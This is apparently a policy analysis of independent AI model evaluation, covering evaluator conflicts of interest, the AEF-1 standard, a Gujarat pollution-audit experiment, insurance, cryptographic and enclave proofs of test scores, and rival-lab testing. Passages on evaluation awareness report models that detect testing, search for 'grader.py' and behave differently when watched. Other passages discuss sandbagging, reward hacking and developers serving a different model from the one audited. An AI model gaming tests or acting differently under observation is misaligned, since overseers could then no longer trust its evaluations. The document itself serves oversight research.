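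Chiodo and Edwards were also sceptical about redaction. Chiodo thought that a company that reserved the right to withhold material in its first proposal had "already lost the game in terms of safety". This seems too strong, because some details could help an attacker or a competitor. Edwards argued more persuasively that decisions about redaction would be political and commercial, not technical. Even under a rule against hiding unfavourable findings, the company still decides what counts as proprietary, and METR's study of Anthropic showed how much of the important evidence can fall into that category.

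The model may also behave differently for an evaluator than for the public. In August 2026, Transluce reported an experiment in which researchers gave models the same tasks but varied who seemed to be asking. The average effects were small, but when the person appeared to work at an AI lab, the models tended to give more cautious answers, and their reasoning was longer and more critical.

This could be a particular problem for embedded evaluators. If someone tests a model from inside OpenAI, using its devices and internal tools, the model may be more likely to infer that the user is a lab employee. Working inside the company would then make the model's ordinary behaviour harder to observe, even though it makes the company easier to examine. Evaluators can reduce the effect by disguising their identity, but they need to know which clues the model is using.

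Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models' reasoning sometimes showed that they recognised who was asking, but that newer models' reasoning no longer did. "We don't really know how to solve it as a field," Steinhardt said.

Evaluation awareness was already increasing in 2025. In the November talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), who heads Apollo, put the rate at 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Hobbhahn described models that searched for files such as "grader.py" and reasoned about what the grader wanted. Covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers suppressed this awareness and decreased when they strengthened it. If a model knows it is being tested, a good result may therefore overstate how well it would otherwise behave.

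Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need white-box access, which lets them examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. Chiodo would instead sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objected that reading random conversations doesn't reveal new problems before they happen.

OpenAI's replay of past ChatGPT conversations before a release partly answers that objection, though it works less well for uses that have emerged since those conversations.

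## How independent are the outside evaluators?

Apollo criticised OpenAI publicly while it still needed OpenAI's cooperation to finish its assessment, when another evaluator might have kept quiet. Evaluators can depend on developers for income, further assignments, access to models and their staff's future careers. Any of these ties can make them more lenient, even if no developer asks them to be.

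### Fees and free services

Evaluators disagree about whether to take developers' money. METR takes none and is funded mainly by donations, although it uses the companies' models for free. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, asks some companies to cover its costs and discloses when they do.

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay, as their counterparts in older industries do, and Apollo generally charges a market rate. It accepts no payment that depends on the result and no separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates. It also keeps staff off evaluations of companies in which they have a financial interest.

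An evaluator paid a fixed fee may still want its contract renewed. Suppose it expects to do four evaluations a year for a company over three years. If a harsh first report would end the relationship, an honest evaluator could lose the other eleven fees.

The best-known funding dispute in AI evaluation concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI released in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch AI disclosed only around then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to most of the solutions. Epoch AI's contract had prevented it from disclosing OpenAI's role earlier, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying.

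OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and nobody has shown that it did. But readers in December 2024 could not have known that the company reporting the score also owned the problems. In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 and got a lower score, about 10%. The released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested, so the gap isn't evidence of cheating. Epoch AI's decision to publish the lower score does suggest that OpenAI's money had not stopped it from reporting an unfavorable result.

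### Selection and future access

An evaluator that takes no money still needs an invitation to see a company's internal records. OpenAI chose the four organisations in its pilot, and Anthropic chose the evaluators it announced in October. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) says AI safety claims rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on vendors they select. This is too strong, since government institutes also test models and anyone can test a public product.

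Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported that the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". It also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. By Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they examine or depend on it financially.

Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but in December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership under which about 30,000 Accenture employees would train to use Claude. An unfavourable report could harm that business relationship even if Anthropic paid nothing for the evaluation. Financial auditors face the same problem when they also sell consulting to the companies they audit, a practice the US Securities and Exchange Commission restricted in 2003.

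Future access is harder to regulate because developers can withhold it without giving a reason. With only a few frontier developers, an evaluator that lost the trust of one would lose much of its potential work. Developers may also hold powers they never use. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report, Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic made no redactions and that their conclusions did not change. That is reassuring about this review, but evaluators who know about a veto may soften their wording in advance without fully realizing it.

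### Jobs and shares

Evaluators and developers recruit from the same small pool of researchers. In a fundraising post, Elizabeth Barnes of METR wrote that METR has to hire people who might otherwise work at AI companies, and that those companies' rising pay limits how many it can hire. Researchers who join METR can also later accept a company's offer.

METR's important study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models appeared shortly before Anthropic's planned sale of shares to the public. Bak-Coleman points out that one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, citing METR's own disclosure in the report. Readers still can't tell whether the job talks affected that person's judgment, particularly as Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence.

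Shareholdings can connect an evaluator to a developer's competitor as well as to the developer. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, as part of a $50 million funding round. Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. If Anthropic still has its stake, it could benefit from a Goodfire report that made OpenAI look bad, or from what Goodfire learned about OpenAI's training. Bak-Coleman notes that the announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The risk of a biased verdict is also smaller with Goodfire than it would be with METR or Apollo, because Goodfire mainly helps OpenAI debug its training.

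### Shared donors

Evaluators funded by donations avoid the most direct conflict of interest, but their donors may also have invested in the AI companies. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, Page Hedley, who runs the standards group Guidelight, was a policy adviser at OpenAI and later worked for Longview Philanthropy, a charity whose pooled funds support METR.

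METR also lists donations recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) raised a similar question about a UN panel on AI, reporting that it had close ties to donors who had financed companies the panel assessed.

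It is unclear which way such donors would push an evaluator. Tallinn has warned for years that AI could cause a catastrophe, and a donor with that view might welcome an alarming report about a company in which he owns shares. Bak-Coleman is partly concerned about legitimacy. If BP and Shell's investors funded the charities that paid for inspections of the two companies, the public would probably not call the inspectors independent, however honest they were.

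These cases show that the ties exist, but not that any AI evaluator changed a finding because of them. There are too few evaluations to test for that statistically. Researchers in finance and environmental regulation have had far more data.

### When the client pays

Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond issuers chose and paid the agencies that rated their bonds. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. Of the mortgage securities given the top rating that year, 83% were later downgraded. The agencies' models had also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall, so the downgrades don't prove that fees corrupted the ratings.

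Two studies separate incentives from skill more successfully. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites Griffin and Tang's work on a single rating agency. The agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team that dealt with clients, and the gap between the two predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

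Duflo and colleagues tested the problem in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants likely to pollute heavily have had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The rules looked strict. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, could audit at most 15 plants a year, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. An audit firm could serve the same plant for only three years in a row.

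The audits revealed very little about whether a plant was breaking pollution limits. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, usually less than the cost of taking all the readings. Auditors and plants told Duflo and colleagues that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, an air pollutant, but the researchers found that 59% did. Even if every plant the auditors reported was over the limit, about 56% of the plants they passed were too, so a pass lowered the chance of a violation from 59% to 56% at best.

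The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. In half of them, chosen at random, the researchers and the regulator changed four things.

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- A separate technical agency repeated a random sample of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that the chance of a repeat check was 20%.
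- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the limit. The new rules lowered that rate by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors worked in both groups of plants at the same time, and they reported more truthfully where the new rules applied. So incompetence alone does not explain the false reports under the old system.

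Average plant emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to lose from an accurate report.

Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of any one. They found non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped in the second year. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries.

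Two technicians who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers, but METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it treated cheating. Paying AI evaluators to match a second evaluator might therefore mostly teach them to use the same method. The regulator in Gujarat could also close a plant, whereas AI developers have seldom faced binding action over an adverse finding. Still, the same auditors in the experiment behaved differently under different rules, so it is hard to dismiss concerns about how evaluators are selected and paid as an insult to honest professionals.

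### What AEF-1 requires

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published a standard for its own field on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Transluce founded and chairs the forum. The standard, AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, includes a checklist that evaluators can publish with their reports.

SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, groups the requirements under five headings. Evaluators should obtain enough access and resources, or say that they did not. They should take no payment that depends on the results, accept no organisational or financial control by the developer, and disclose other relevant conflicts. They should choose their own methods and control the analysis and the writing. They should describe their methods and results in enough detail for readers to interpret them. Finally, they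 should protect sensitive information. The developer may not use redaction to hide poor performance, and the report should state whether any redactions affected its conclusions.

Much of this is stricter than what developers have sometimes offered. Anthropic's right to veto METR's October review, for instance, is hard to reconcile with an evaluator's control over its own findings. On conflicts of interest, however, AEF-1 relies heavily on disclosure, so the choice of questions on the checklist matters a great deal.

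### Bak-Coleman's objections

One question on the checklist is whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor, so an evaluator who left the developer last month can answer no. Bak-Coleman gives the example of a former OpenAI employee at METR who contributed to its report assessing OpenAI and other companies. The report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention the earlier job. A contributor to a Transluce evaluation of GPT-4o had previously consulted for OpenAI on that model's persuasion risks. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors to disclose competing interests from the previous 48 months.

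This objection is convincing, and the forum could address it by adding one question. The same is true of job offers. In its Anthropic study, METR correctly recorded "no" for simultaneous employment and disclosed the job talks separately. A less careful evaluator could have given the same answer without disclosing the talks.

AEF-1 also has a general clause that requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. Read broadly, it covers recent jobs, pending offers and personal ties. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, takes money from a charity run by the company's investor, and accepts a job from the company during the evaluation. None of the checklist's specific questions would require him to disclose any of this. The general clause arguably would, but people are poor judges of which of their own interests are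 relevant, so journals ask about particular ones.

AEF-1 forbids a company from controlling its own evaluator but does not expressly forbid a competitor from doing so. OpenAI could in principle control an evaluator of Anthropic, although the evaluator would have to disclose any equity stake. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology go further when they write medical guidelines. They treat ties to makers of competing products as relevant, so a panel member with such a tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects. The question matters because of cases like Goodfire, but a minority investment is not control, and Bak-Coleman has not found a case where a competitor controlled an evaluator.

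The objections about future access and donors are harder to address. An evaluator can disclose that it hopes for more access, but every evaluator hopes for that, so readers learn nothing from the disclosure. Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. METR publishes a list of major donors, but readers have to investigate each donor's holdings themselves.

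After Bak-Coleman's first essay appeared in November, people involved in the forum replied by pointing to AEF-1, and Bak-Coleman responded in the December essay. The forum had already gone beyond AEF-1 in some respects. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from September, states that frontier AI companies should not own or govern embedded evaluators or do other significant business with them. This wording covers competitors, and it seems hard to reconcile with Accenture's role at Anthropic. The letter also calls for protection from retaliation and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. But it is an appeal to companies, and evaluators can comply with AEF-1 without meeting the letter's conditions.

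Some members have stricter rules of their own. METR used to be open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, within limits, but now refuses them from employees of frontier companies. The test in its conflict-of-interest policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details of a conflict would have materially less trust in the assessment. Bak-Coleman thinks the forum's members would fail this test because of their donors and former employers. Some readers will agree, but the evidence does not support calling the evaluations "clearly captured". METR corrected Anthropic's account of its own threshold, and Apollo quarrelled with OpenAI within weeks of joining its pilot.

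### Cooling-off periods and fee caps

A cooling-off period bars people from evaluating a company for some time after they leave it, or from joining a company they have just evaluated. This deals directly with the problem of job offers, but people who understand how frontier models are trained have usually worked for the companies that train them. Four years is reasonable for disclosure, but a ban of that length would exclude most of the people with useful experience, because someone who left an AI company four years ago left around the time ChatGPT first appeared. A ban on joining a company after evaluating it would make evaluators' jobs less attractive, and METR already struggles to compete with the companies' pay.

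A fee cap limits how much of an evaluator's income can come from one client. In the European Union, if a client, usually a listed company or a bank, provides more than 15% of an audit firm's fees for three years running, the firm has to raise the matter with the client's audit committee. An AI evaluator with a strict 15% limit would need at least seven clients. Only six companies signed the White House accord, so an evaluator under that limit would also need income from governments, donors or less advanced developers.

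Capping the price of each audit would be a mistake. In Gujarat, low prices were a sign that auditors were not doing the work, and an experiment there raised the fee.

### Pooled funding and assignment

With pooled funding, developers pay into a common fund that pays the evaluators, so no company can punish an evaluator by withholding payment. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes an AI Assessment Fund of this kind, on the grounds that philanthropy is too unpredictable and too small to support the field. It suggests that the Frontier Model Forum bring together the founding members and provide the initial funding.

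Running the fund through the Frontier Model Forum would be a quick way to start, but the Forum belongs to the developers. An evaluator that offended one member might worry about how all of them would react. A company can also stop contributing to a voluntary fund. In Gujarat, the pool operated alongside a regulator that required plants to submit audits and an experiment that stopped them from choosing their auditors.

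If a regulator assigned evaluators, developers could not choose a lenient one or dismiss a harsh one. Assignment works best when there are many qualified evaluators. If only three organisations could examine a frontier developer's training runs, random assignment would change little, and each would soon know the secrets of several competitors. The regulator would also need enough expertise to tell good evaluators from bad ones.

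Repeat checks would also be less effective in AI, because there are fewer audits. Suppose an auditor falsifies every audit and each has an independent 20% chance of a repeat check. The chance that at least one gets checked in a year is about 96% with 15 audits and 49% with three. A regulator could compensate by checking more often, but the developer would have to give a second team the same access for every check.

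### Making insurers pay for mistakes

Some proposals would have governments license private bodies to certify AI developers. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay in AI Frontiers, objects that developers would typically select and pay these certifiers. It proposes that governments instead require developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers would lose money if they underestimated the risk.

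Suppose a developer has a 3% chance each year of causing a $1 billion loss that its insurer would have to cover. The expected cost is $30 million a year. An insurer that mistakenly put the chance at 1% and charged $12 million would lose an average of $18 million a year, while a certifier that made the same mistake would keep its fee. The developer would still choose its insurer, but an insurer that attracted customers by being lenient would eventually lose money on claims.

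Insurers usually estimate risk from past claims, but there are hardly any claims for catastrophic harm from AI. Suppose six developers operated for five years without a major loss, which gives 30 company-years of experience. The table shows how little an insurer could conclude from that record if the risk were constant and independent across companies.

| True yearly chance of a $1 billion loss | Expected cost per company per year | Chance of no loss in 30 company-years |
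|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1 million | 97% |
| 1% | $10 million | 74% |
| 5% | $50 million | 21% |
| 10% | $100 million | 4% |

A clean record would make a 10% risk unlikely, but it would hardly distinguish a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk, for which the fair premium is ten times higher. The record would be even less informative in practice because the models in the fifth year would be very different from those in the first. Competition could make the errors worse. If five insurers made honest but uncertain estimates and the developer took the cheapest quote, the winner would probably be the insurer that underestimated the risk most. Developers on Chatbot Arena benefited from the same selection effect when they published the best of many scores.

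Insurance also gives weak incentives to prevent the largest harms. An insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion loses no more from a $100 billion disaster than from a $1 billion one. It has no financial reason to care about harm for which no court could award damages, or which would bankrupt it anyway. Insurers would have more claims to learn from for ordinary harms, such as an agent deleting a customer's data, so they could probably price those risks much sooner.

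Freedman and Hadfield's objection that insurers first need a trusted outside assessment also applies here. Insurers would probably have to hire evaluators such as METR or Apollo. This would still be an improvement, because the evaluator's client would lose money if a dangerous developer passed. But insurers would be drawing on the same few people. For example, Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser to Transluce.

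## Can a developer prove its claims without being trusted?

Insurers would have to rely on the same few evaluators as everyone else, so it would help if some claims needed no trusted evaluator. A Lean proof already needs none, because anyone can rerun the kernel to check it. Cryptography and secure chips can do something similar for test scores, although they prove less than this suggests.

### Fingerprints published in advance

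A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, its fingerprint. Changing one letter of the file changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint. Publishing a fingerprint therefore commits the publisher to a file without revealing the file.

Suppose an evaluator writes a file of 200 secret questions and publishes the file's fingerprint in March, tests a model in April, and releases the questions in June. Anyone can then compute the fingerprint of the released file and compare it with the one from March. If they match, the evaluator did not drop awkward questions after seeing the score.

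A developer can commit to a model in the same way. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has the developer commit to the model's weights before the auditor chooses any questions, so the developer can't tune the model to the test.

Commitments also work for predictions. If OpenAI published a fingerprint of its forecasts of a model's behaviour before the usage data came in, outsiders could later confirm that nobody had changed them. If a forecast says only "pass" or "fail", readers could work it out by computing the fingerprint of each word, so the forecaster should add a long random string to the file before fingerprinting it. A dishonest forecaster could publish fingerprints of ten forecasts and reveal only the correct one, much as developers could pick their best variant on Chatbot Arena. Readers therefore need to know how many fingerprints the company published and to see all the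 files.

Fingerprints take so little effort to create that evaluators could use them now. For example, METR could publish a fingerprint of the unredacted version of its Anthropic study. This would reveal nothing, but a regulator who obtained that version years later could confirm that it was the one METR wrote.

However, a fingerprint doesn't show which file produced an answer. Meta's entry on Chatbot Arena differed from the Llama 4 model that the public could download. Arena could have used a fingerprint of the entry to detect the difference only if it knew that the fingerprinted file was producing the answers its users saw. If Meta ran the entry on its own servers, Arena would have had to trust Meta about that.

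### Tests inside secure hardware

Some chips can run a program in an enclave, an encrypted part of a computer that the computer's owner can't read or alter. In hardware attestation, the chip signs a statement of which program is running, using a key that never leaves the hardware.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses it to design a safety test for a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other.

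1. The auditor agrees on the questions and the scoring program with a regulator.
2. An enclave starts up from published software and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a statement that confirms both.
3. The developer encrypts its model for the enclave, and the auditor does the same with the test. Neither can see the other's files.
4. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall score. The chip signs a statement that ties the score to the fingerprints of the model, the questions and the scoring program.
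5. The signed statement goes into a public log.

A reader can check the signature, compare the fingerprints with those in the log, and inspect the enclave's software. The reader never sees the model or the questions, and doesn't have to trust the developer or the auditor to report the score correctly.

The prototype was slow. Schnabl and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small model even then, in Amazon's Nitro enclaves on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. To fit it in the available memory, they had to compress its weights to 4 bits each. The enclave processed 1.84 tokens per second, against 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU, so a test of a million tokens would take about six days instead of 83 minutes. Based on the paper's price table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as a GPU. The introduction says 21.7 times, but the table gives that ratio for a CPU without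 an enclave. The compressed model also scored lower on a test of academic knowledge, 51.4% against 58.9%, so the audit would have understated what the full model knew.

Much of the overhead came from running on CPUs. Schnabl and colleagues expected that GPUs with secure hardware could reduce it to about five times the ordinary cost. They also noted that a secure enclave could not yet span several GPUs, and the largest models need more than one.

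This method requires readers to trust the hardware maker instead of the developer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves. In the prototype, readers have to trust Amazon, which is a large investor in Anthropic and so has a financial interest in the result of an Anthropic audit. The developer could run the same test on chips from several makers, so that faking a score would require defeating the protections on all of them. But then a flaw in any one of the chips could leak the model.

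### Proofs that hide the model

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation gave a certain result without revealing its private inputs, and it requires no trust in a chip maker. Running a language model mostly involves multiplications and additions, plus some functions whose values can be stored in a table. The developer writes all of this as equations, commits to every number in them, including the model's weights, then answers random challenges from the checker.

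A few challenges can catch a single false number among billions because the developer has to encode the numbers as polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree 1,000 can agree at no more than 1,000 points. If the checker picks one point at random out of a trillion, a false polynomial has at most a one in a billion chance of passing. Real systems make the chance far smaller, and add randomness so that the answers reveal nothing about the weights.

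In the design by Liang and colleagues, the auditor first decides how to score the model, the developer then commits to the weights, and the auditor sends the questions last. The developer returns a score with a proof, which for the smaller models is about 17 to 20 megabytes and takes less than half a second to check. The developer sees the questions, so it could train its next model on them. An enclave avoids this problem because it can keep both the test and the model secret.

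Producing the proof takes the most resources. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) surveys these requirements, and the table combines one of its figures with figures from newer work.

| System | Model size (parameters) | Tokens proved per second | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | About 2.6 | Yes |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | About 3.9 | Yes, by design |
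| Sable | 32 billion | About 44 | No |
| FlashProve | 401 billion, with 16 billion used per token | About 111 | Yes |

The systems ran on different hardware and prove somewhat different things, so the table is only a rough guide. Liang and colleagues timed separate components on synthetic data and added up the times, but did not prove a real model's score from start to finish.

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proved all the calculations behind a 4,096-token request to Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for about 6.4 cents. Proofs took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. A question-and-answer test with 1,000 answers of that length would take 26 hours and cost about $64, which is affordable. But one attempt at a hacking task with a budget of 100 million tokens would take about 26 days on one GPU and cost over $1,500, even if the cost per token didn't rise with longer contexts. The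 proof would also cover only the model's calculations, not whether the simulated network behaved properly.

Each Sable proof reveals a little about the model's weights, and Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. Sable is therefore meant for open-weight models, which outsiders with enough computing power can already test.

Anthropic's FlashProve hides the model's weights. Anthropic proved the protocol's security in Lean but only tested the programs that implement it. According to Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, it checks only one token in every 1,024 by default and does not check that a reply is complete.

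Both systems prove statements about a modified copy of the model. Ordinary models use arithmetic whose rounding can change with the hardware and with how the server groups requests, so the same model can answer the same prompt differently. Solberg replaced this with exact whole-number arithmetic. On a set of Wikipedia articles, the copy of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. Copies of two newer models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. A developer that served the original would therefore have proved the score of a slightly different model.

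Other researchers have reduced the computation required by proving less. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes proofs of a sample of a model's layers, including a single run with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. A checker that sampled eight of 80 layers would almost certainly catch a developer that swapped in a different model, but would miss a change to a single layer 90% of the time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports a method that takes milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for zkLLM on a 7-billion-parameter model. The method replaces cryptographic assumptions with the assumption that dishonest computations differ measurably from honest ones, which experiments can support but not prove.

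Proofs about training are much further off. Liang and colleagues cite a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step for a network with 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would take nearly three years. A developer can't yet prove, for example, that it never penalised a large model for admitting to reward hacking. Google accidentally penalised a model for this in a small training run.

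### What a valid proof leaves open

Suppose a developer wants to show that its new model would be little help to someone attacking a power grid. It publishes the model's fingerprint, and an auditor publishes the fingerprints of 200 tasks and a scoring program. An enclave runs the test, and the chip signs a score of 8 out of 200. The developer also produces a zero-knowledge proof of the same score. A reader who checks all this can be almost certain that the model with that fingerprint solved eight of those tasks, as scored by that program.

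But the tasks may be the wrong ones, for instance if they test knowledge of control systems rather than the ability to break into a network. An expert would have to read the tasks to find out, and the public would have to trust that expert's opinion.

The auditor may also have failed to elicit the model's full ability. A larger token budget might have raised the score, as it did in the UK AI Security Institute's test of hacking skill. If the auditor released the scoring program, a reader could find the budget there, but not the score a larger budget would have produced. The signature and the proof would also be valid if the model recognised the test and deliberately did badly, because its score of 8 would still be genuine.

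After the test, the developer could serve its customers a different model. Xia and colleagues give the example of a provider that quietly substitutes a smaller or more heavily compressed one. To guard against this, Schnabl and colleagues run the deployed model in an enclave too, which compares the model's fingerprint with that of the audited model and stops if they differ. Each reply comes with a signed statement that ties it to the model and the audit score, and the user's software can check that statement.

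Even then, the guarantee covers only what the fingerprint includes. Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons missed conversations with contractors for 11 months. A gap like that can open and close without any change to the model, so the model's fingerprint would stay the same. Under attested deployment, an audit would lapse automatically whenever the model was updated, because the fingerprint would change. A developer that updates its model every week would therefore need a new test every week, which would be costly.

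Liang and colleagues write that their certificate "should not be read as a broader guarantee about a model's safety". I think its main value is that people can argue about whether the test was any good instead of whether the developer reported the score honestly.

### Tests by a competitor

A competitor has the skill and the motive to test a model hard. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal alignment tests on each other's public models. Each company kept control of its own models and relaxed some of their safeguards for the tests. Both companies published reports that August, but neither report included a proof that its results were correct.

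OpenAI (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were very good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, slightly better than its own o3. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. On tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's models answered more often but made more things up.

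Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, rated o3 better aligned than Claude Opus 4 on most measures, but found GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini more willing than comparable Claude models to help with misuse. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) adds that the help included detailed instructions for making drugs.

The most credible of these findings are the ones that favoured the other company, because a rival's bias is the opposite of a developer's. In the earlier example, 1,000 of 10,000 releases were faulty. If a hostile rival passed 80% of sound releases and 5% of faulty ones, a release it passed would have only a 0.7% chance of being faulty, compared with 2.2% after a pass from the disinterested examiner. Praise from a rival is therefore strong evidence. Criticism from a rival needs checking, because a release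 it failed would have only a 35% chance of being faulty, compared with 82% for one the examiner failed.

Unfamiliarity can distort the results even when the rival means well. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, the Claude models looked worse than o3 until OpenAI corrected for errors by its automatic grader. Another test probably made the Claude models look better than they were, because OpenAI's testers developed the attacks against OpenAI's models and then replayed them on Claude. OpenAI warned readers against drawing sweeping conclusions from the comparison.

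The arrangement has proved hard to sustain. Soon after the tests, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's special access in a dispute over terms of use, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two companies later almost agreed to test each other's models. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, reported that they abandoned the deal at the contract stage for unknown reasons.

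In September 2026, Elon Musk, who has his own AI company, called for developers to test each other's models before release. He argued that competitors would warn of any problem they found, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026), a Chinese news report. They might, but the proposal would also give Musk's company an early look at its rivals' products.

Ehsan, who writes for investors, suggests why a company might refuse to let a rival test its model. The rival would learn the model's weaknesses and could use its answers to train a cheaper imitation. A written warning from the rival would also be damaging evidence in court if the developer released the model anyway and it caused harm. Because a company that agrees takes on risks its competitors can avoid by refusing, Ehsan doubts that such testing can remain voluntary.

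Competition law could be another obstacle, though OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that two senators had nevertheless proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about serious risks.

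Cooperation can also weaken the rivalry that makes these tests useful. Two companies that repeatedly test each other have a reason to be lenient, since either could answer a harsh report with one of its own. Ehsan warns that they could end up certifying each other and keeping smaller companies out, with little gain in safety. Having OpenAI test Anthropic, Anthropic test Google and Google test OpenAI would make direct retaliation harder, but all three dislike bad publicity and could still agree to be lenient.

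## What do laws require of developers and auditors?

Competitors can test a company's AI models only with its consent, and most other outside evaluations have also been voluntary. Laws can make evaluation mandatory. California already requires the largest developers to publish their own safety assessments and report serious incidents, and New York will do so from January 2027. The European Union's code of practice also calls for testing by outsiders, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. When these rules call for an outside examiner, the developer normally chooses it.

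### Self-assessment in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires a developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part, but the law does not require it to use any.

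The state can punish materially false or misleading statements about these risks, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. This would cover an outright lie, but probably not wording that is merely reassuring. For instance, Anthropic's public statement about how much AI had sped up its research was accurate but more reassuring than its private estimate.

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to a July 2025 committee analysis from the California State Assembly. The final law does not require audits. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without outside verification, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

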